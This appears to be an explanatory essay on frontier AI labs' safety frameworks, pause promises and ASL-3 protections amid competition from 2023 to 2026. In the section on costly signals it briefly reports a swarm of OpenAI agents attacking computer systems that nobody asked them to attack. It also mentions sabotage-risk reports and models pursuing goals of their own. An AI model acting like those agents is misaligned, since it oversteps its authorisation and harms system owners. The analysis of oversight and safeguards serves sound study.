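# Safety measures that frontier AI companies adopted while competition grew, 2023–2026

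## The race-to-the-bottom argument and how to test it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, researchers, investors and computing power, and many people expect this competition to make AI less safe. They fear what is usually called a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety standards because its rivals may do so, until the whole industry works to standards that few companies would have chosen on their own.

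Frontier AI companies adopted new safety measures between 2023 and 2026, even as competition grew. They published safety policies, put filters on their products, let outsiders test their models and in some cases held models back. Whether these measures count against the race-to-the-bottom argument depends on what the argument predicts and how much the companies gave up to adopt them.

Three terms come up in nearly every case. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections under such a framework, such as the point where a model could give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Red-teaming means paid or invited attempts to defeat a system's safeguards so that the company can find and fix weaknesses.

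### The argument as a two-company game

Suppose two labs, A and B, are building similar models, and each must decide how much time, staff and computing power to spend on safety work, which delays release. In the table below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B keeps up its safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps up its safety work** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
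| **A cuts it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by also being careful and 4 by cutting safety work, because A then reaches the market first. If B cuts, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and keep roughly the same places in the race.

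The idea has roots in the economics of patent races, where the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. In 2016 Armstrong and colleagues built a model of this kind for AI, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out. Each of *n* companies picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system avoids a disaster if it wins. Cutting safety raises a company's chance of winning. The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which runs from 0 (a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself) to 1 (a rival's win is as bad for it as a disaster). Averaged over differences in ability, every company has the same chance of winning, and its expected payoff is

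(1/*n*) × *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *e*) × *S*

where *S* is the expected level of safety. Take two companies and an enmity of 0.5. If *S* is 0.9, each company can expect 0.675. If both cut until *S* is 0.6, each can expect 0.45, and its chance of winning is still one half. The formula also suggests when the pressure to cut should be weak. With enmity at zero a company loses nothing when a rival wins, so it has no reason to take risks in order to get there first.

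The harm from cutting safety may come long after the benefits. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game in which a company that chooses "Unsafe" earns 2.4 in that round if its rival chooses "Safe", and 2.0 if the rival also chooses "Unsafe". Choosing "Safe" earns 1.0 or 0.6. Within a single round, two unsafe companies therefore do better than two safe ones. The penalty is a later risk that depends on how often a company chose "Unsafe" over the whole race, while the company that has made the most progress can win a prize of 100. This is probably closer to the real situation than the simple table, because a lab sees revenue from an early release within weeks, while the harm from a skipped test may never come.

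In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose "Unsafe". The participants weren't running real companies, so the result tells us little about the size of the effect at a real lab. But it suggests that the temptation to act unsafely depends on a company's position in the race as well as on its character.

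Other models allow for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can pause, race at full speed or do anything in between, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. In one pattern of play, equally advanced firms both pause as long as they are not too far above the threshold, and race once they are well beyond it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that, in a game of this type, endless racing is sustainable when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, and that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

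Outside pressure can also change the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that companies might cut back on safety until winning is barely worth it, but describes how regulators and consumers can together raise the "bottom", the minimum level of safety, to one they find acceptable.

These models predict that companies will do less safety work than they would without the race, not that they will do none. That makes the argument hard to refute, because nobody can observe the world without the race. A lab may spend more on safety every year and still spend too little, if the dangers grow faster than the spending.

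### The reply: a race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that commercial pressure can drive standards down. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's answer is to make safety something AI companies compete on. He gave a fuller account two months later.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice spreads in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once they are published, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. In his longest example, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice, and that customers and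 the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The claim is that being careful brings its own rewards. If a reputation for care attracts enough good researchers and large customers, the table's payoff for staying careful while a rival cuts could rise from 1 to 3. That is more than the 2 that comes from cutting, so the trap would disappear. The argument is coherent, and parts of it are easy to believe, since labs compete hard for a small pool of researchers. But the evidence for it here is a chief executive's statement about his own company, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them.

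Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) bases his objection on this in his blog, thezvi. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because the "top" Anthropic has in mind is still far from adequate. He adds that a company can also raise standards from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is weaker from there.

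Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruits. Applicants to Anthropic may cite a safety practice because they need to fit the company's culture, which could mislead rival companies about how much applicants care about the practice. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Both sides accept that competition can spread safety practices and that it speeds up development. They disagree about which effect is larger, and a list of safety measures cannot settle that question.

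### How much competition grew

The safety measures of these years are puzzling because competition was strong. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $5 billion that August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company took in about $17 billion, or some $68 billion a year at that pace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected his company to end 2025 at $20 billion in annualized revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the figure at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, with no growth over the previous two months. The two companies count revenue differently,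 so their totals are only roughly comparable.

The companies' behaviour is better evidence of rivalry than rising revenue, which could mean a growing market with room for everyone. In late 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" and put off work on advertising and shopping tools so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025). In 2026, OpenAI won back ground from Anthropic partly through what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts.

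Technical leads also became much shorter. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, which OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has held first place for much more than three months. From February 2024 through June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That count includes times when a lab's new model overtook its own earlier one. Globaia, using the same index over a longer period, counts 12 changes between labs. Even by the lower count, every leading lab has regularly been behind, the position in which the experiment described above found the strongest temptation to cut safety.

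### Why the cost of a measure matters

When a company in this position announces a safety measure, outsiders must guess its motives. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readings of Amodei's September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing to a proposal that falls far short of what is needed. Readers cannot tell from the essay alone which reading is right, because a careless company could have published the same words.

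The standard economic approach to this problem comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers 2. Education adds nothing to their productivity, but an amount *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers will forgo education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and able workers will get *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

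The same reasoning applies to AI companies. A costly signal is an act that shows a company is careful because a careless company would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose that being thought careful is worth 10 to any company, in recruits, customers and goodwill from regulators, and that a measure costs a careful company 6 and a careless one 14. The careful company gains 4 by adopting it and the careless one would lose 4, so only the careful company adopts it. If a measure costs each of them 1, both gain 9 by adopting it, so an observer can't tell from its adoption which company is careful.

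Safety measures are a greater burden for a careless company because it has more left to fix. Letting outside testers in, for instance, is harder for a lab that would have to delay a release to fix its worst problems than for one that has already fixed them.

The signal also stops working if the reward is too large. If a reputation for care became worth 20, perhaps because a company was about to sell shares to the public, the careless company would gain 6 by adopting the measure it used to avoid. A large sacrifice doesn't prove care by itself either. Spence points out that a signal can separate people by one kind of ability and not by another. A lab with a big lead or plenty of cash may lose less from a long delay, so the delay would show outsiders that the lab is rich or ahead, but not whether it is careful.

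His employers see how their workers perform and can correct their beliefs. Observers of AI companies lack this advantage, because a careless lab may go for years without a catastrophe and keep its reputation.

### Five questions for each case

These points raise five questions about each measure. What did the company give up to adopt it? Can outsiders check it? Can the company quietly undo it? Did rivals adopt it too? Did it have another cause, such as a law, an incident or customer demand?

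The cost of a safety measure should include time as well as money. Spence counts time as a cost, and in AI it may be the main one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be most useful to know how much more the measure would have cost a careless company, but nobody publishes that figure, so it has to be a matter of judgement.

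A safety measure works as a signal only if outsiders can check it. Otherwise, they have only the company's word. Checking also matters for the race itself if Fudenberg and Koh are right that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Outsiders can test a filter on a public product fairly easily, but they can't easily test how well a company guards its own computers.

The question about undoing a measure applies mostly to promises. A company gives up little by making a promise until it has to keep it. If the careless company in the example could gain its 10 and drop the measure before giving up most of the 14, it would adopt the measure as readily as the careful one. This is a real concern because companies have weakened some of their early promises to pause.

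The race to the top predicts imitation, so its most direct test is whether rivals followed. The answer needs to be read together with the last question. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in. This looks like a race to the top, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, whatever Anthropic did. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei gave the incident as one of the reasons for his proposals.

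Such causes often overlap, and outsiders may not see all of them. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that are not obvious.

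## Published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

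These frameworks are conditional promises, so they place a significant burden on a company only when one of its models crosses a threshold. Several companies changed their promises as their models approached those thresholds.

### What companies promised in Seoul, and who kept the promise

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below that point. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep it below that point. The companies were to publish frameworks setting this out before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

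The pledge was voluntary and each company set its own thresholds, so a company could meet the pledge and still accept risks that others would find intolerable.

More companies signed later. By December 2025, the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered 20 companies, 12 of which had published a framework.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
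| Had published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The number of companies with published frameworks was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Three of the companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the other nine published theirs afterwards, mostly around the time of the Paris summit. xAI's was at first only a draft, and Nvidia's came later than the rest.

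Companies probably published their frameworks when they did more because governments had asked for them and set a deadline than because the companies were competing for recruits. The spread of frameworks does look like the imitation that the race to the top predicts, and Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The number of published frameworks is weak evidence of their quality, and METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

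### How one framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers several dangers, including the risk that people without specialist training could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. A model meets the threshold for this risk if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and then use, such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

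The next step is to test whether a model has reached the threshold, and Anthropic's rules for this have become less exact. Its 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months and a safety buffer, so that tests would catch a dangerous ability well before a model fully had it. In October 2024, Anthropic switched to a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines processing power with better algorithms) or after six months of other improvements. It also stopped fixing the tests in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will settle the question, but it promises to publish its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

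Anthropic requires ASL-3 protections for any model that reaches the threshold, and first activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The protections include classifiers (separate models that read conversations and block forbidden content), rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or deployment. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

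The final decision usually rests with executives who are also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

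Anthropic has disclosed some lapses from the first year of its safety policy. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse is more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It dealt with the late round partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That reasoning may well be right, but the change also shows how easily a company can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

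### The same threshold at three companies

The frameworks of all three companies that had one before the Seoul summit cover biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities among the three areas the company tracks, with a lower threshold called High and an upper one called Critical. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a similar threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

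| | Who the model helps | What it helps them do | What the company must have before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
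| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Actors with few resources | Carry out scientific procedures that make a mass-casualty attack much more likely to succeed | A safety case that an internal body has approved |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are concerned about much the same kind of person misusing their models. They differ more in how precisely they specify the safeguards required. Anthropic names a set of existing protections and promises to keep them at least as strong. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the result their safeguards should achieve and leave people inside the company to judge whether they achieve it.

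The frameworks also differ in their baselines. To judge whether a model helps someone, a company must compare what that person could do with and without it. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were whatever is on the market today, each new model would seem to add only a little to the last, and a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any one of them crossing the threshold.

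Anthropic also uses an early baseline for a higher threshold, which covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In February 2026, a model met this threshold if it could significantly help threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists worldwide whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if no AI models were better than those of 2023. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. The new definition is clearer but seems harder to meet. A model that greatly sped up such a team's work without replacing the specialist would probably have met the February threshold but might not meet the new one.

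### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025 the largest companies began to account for competitors in their frameworks. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 version that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do. In its first framework, published the same month, Meta committed to stop developing a model if it reaches the critical risk level, meaning that it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique.

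OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" one if another lab had already released something similar.

The first part of this change is smaller than it sounds, because under either version OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough. The old score measured the risk that remained after OpenAI applied its safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them.

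The clause about rivals loosens OpenAI's commitments by letting it lower its own requirements if another company releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, a condition The Decoder also reported. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

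These conditions offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. Most people who want to misuse a model will now go to the rival, so OpenAI can argue that weakening its safeguards would add little to the total danger. It could let its own rate fall to 30% and still be more careful than the rival. If other companies reason the same way, the least careful one sets the level for all of them, which is the race to the bottom the conditions are meant to prevent. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful of the three conditions, since outsiders would at least know about it.

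OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for minimizing them. OpenAI also promised a new kind of report on how well its safeguards work. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The update also removed persuasion and manipulation from the framework. According to Fortune, OpenAI would instead handle these risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models after release. This may be enough for an ordinary political campaign, but it is a weak safeguard against a model that could change the minds of a whole population, because monitoring that begins after release would start too late.

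### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise had been the best known. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic had originally committed, as quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

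Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both limited to what it calls highly capable models. In the February text, it defined these as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. Anthropic will then hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

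Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind. Competitive pressure is strongest in that situation, which is likely to be common while technical leads last only weeks. The second promise, to be careful if competitors are, is useful because it gives them a reason to be careful too. But it requires strong evidence about every serious competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether the conditions for either promise are met.

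Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to put significant effort into matching any rival's better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome the promise as support for a race to the top.

Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, like the two-company game described earlier. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when speaking to Business Insider. Another argument concerns honesty, since a company that could be forced to stop if its models cross a threshold has a strong reason to decide that they have not.

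Anthropic gave up the promise before ever having to pause under it, and writes in the same document that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken commitment. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, and others asked why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high while releasing the model for sale would not have the same effect.

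Williams and Freund ended up more favourable, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another company had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. The wider exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the many people who thought the promise was firm. Williams and Freund doubt that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that nobody will keep.

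That is a reasonable defence of the new wording, but it also gives more reason to doubt that early promises were evidence of care. If well-informed readers never expected Anthropic to keep its most famous promise when doing so required a large sacrifice, they could not have used the promise to distinguish Anthropic from a careless company.

Version 3.0 weakened other parts of the policy too. Anthropic had planned to protect later models at about RAND Security Level 4, a standard designed to stop governments from stealing model weights. It now recommends this level for the whole industry and no longer promises to reach it alone.

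On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. A model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's framework dropped this threshold for AI research and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the old rule required, but the company no longer had to provide that information.

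Anthropic has since softened its position slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4, from July, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where no promise applies. Amodei announced the training delay of November 2026 in an essay that also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but if Anthropic carried on instead, outsiders could no longer point to a general rule it was breaking.

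### What a framework binds a company to

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect but does not have to give earlier notice. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026.

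Some of the changes came just before a rule would have applied. In mid-May 2025, about a week before the ASL-3 protections came into force, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, and a company learns more about a safeguard when it has to build it. But it also learns how expensive the safeguard is, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed the rule because it understood the safeguard better or because it wanted to avoid the expense.

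OpenAI reached a similar point in August 2026, when it disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It announced the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI was revising its rules for highly dangerous models just as it seemed to have built one, though it was also strengthening its safeguards and had paused some of its work. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for applying the rules, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

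Laws have begun to make some safety duties binding, and companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's compliance framework for California as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". The legal document can also cover risks that the voluntary one leaves out. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations and included harmful manipulation, which it had dropped from its voluntary framework in 2025.

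Without a law, companies follow their frameworks mainly out of fear of public embarrassment and pressure from their own staff. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online with a list of changes, so journalists and critics could see what it had dropped in February 2026 as soon as the new version appeared. Its employees can report breaches anonymously. Since July, Anthropic has promised to show the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because it considers some of the information too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

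Anthropic also argues that public targets push its teams to do work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists such targets, but they are not firm commitments, and the company assesses its own progress. One of the first targets it completed was to launch ambitious security research projects, which did not require the projects to succeed. A harder target was to build a system that could find weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

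Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, stresses how much effort it took to develop them under the old version. Karnofsky speaks for the company that wrote the policy, but Anthropic did build the protections, and it kept them when it dropped the promise to pause.

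## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. The protections included classifiers and controls against theft of the model's weights. The classifiers would be much less useful without the theft controls, because a thief who had the weights could run the model on other computers without the classifiers.

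### What the tests found

Anthropic was already building the protections in October 2024. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, the company decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established a need for them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Sonnet 3.7 needed only ASL-2, the company's baseline standard, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Applying the stronger protections early would give Anthropic practice in running them before they became compulsory.

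Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training, including some without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. One team compiled every version's scores into a report, a second team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which protections the model needed.

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but Anthropic's own tests covered only biology. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. For nuclear and radiological weapons it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results.

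The most direct test measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the new models describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. On average, the internet-only group scored 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%.

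Anthropic considers the risk acceptable if the model multiplies people's scores by no more than 2.8, and the risk significantly higher if it multiplies them by 5 or more. Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53, which is within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided this was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

That seems the right reading of such a small trial. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, so if the true scores lay at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 against 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 against 12). The upper threshold was of little use anyway, because with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores.

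A participant who wrote a good plan would still be far from having a weapon. All the participants made critical errors, and the written exercise did not test whether they had the practical skill and materials that a real attacker would need. But few companies had even this much evidence. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed this trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

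Anthropic also ran tests on the models alone, and set a line for each:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, success within five attempts | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of them | Beat experts on 17 | Beat experts on 17 |
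| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Near human level |
| Getting past DNA suppliers' safety screening | One fully working design that evades several screening methods | None | None |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 exceeded the score meant to indicate that a model had reached the threshold. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considers that test's grading unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

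A stricter company might have concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It might also have hesitated over Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fall between 50% and 80%, a range in which Anthropic's own method calls for more evaluation. Anthropic pointed to Sonnet 4's weaker results elsewhere, including a ratio of 1.70 in the uplift trial. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold, because models already outscored expert virologists on some of the best available tests.

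### Why Anthropic called the step precautionary

Anthropic described the protections as "precautionary and provisional". It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not crossed it.

The decision to apply ASL-3 was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company had chosen to prepare early, but the policy required ASL-3 once tests of Opus 4 proved inconclusive.

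This rule is probably the most useful part of the policy as it stood in 2025. Tests for dangerous abilities often give unclear results, and a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to treat an unclear result as a pass. Anthropic could easily have justified doing so, since the ratio was 2.53 and the limit was 2.8, but it did not.

### How the security controls work

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. It acknowledges that many are established practice at other security-conscious companies, and it describes most of them only in outline.

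Access to the weights requires two-party authorization. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account would still have to deceive a colleague or take over a second account.

Anthropic protects employees' computers with binary allowlisting, which lets a program run only if the company has approved it. This can stop new malware that may get past ordinary antivirus software, which blocks only programs it recognises as harmful. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software block less sophisticated malware, since a skilled attacker may be able to misuse an approved program.

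Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing the code around the weights and the security systems. Some changes now need extra reviewers, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit malicious code under someone else's name. Claude helps review routine changes, and Anthropic reports that the new rules have not slowed its engineers much.

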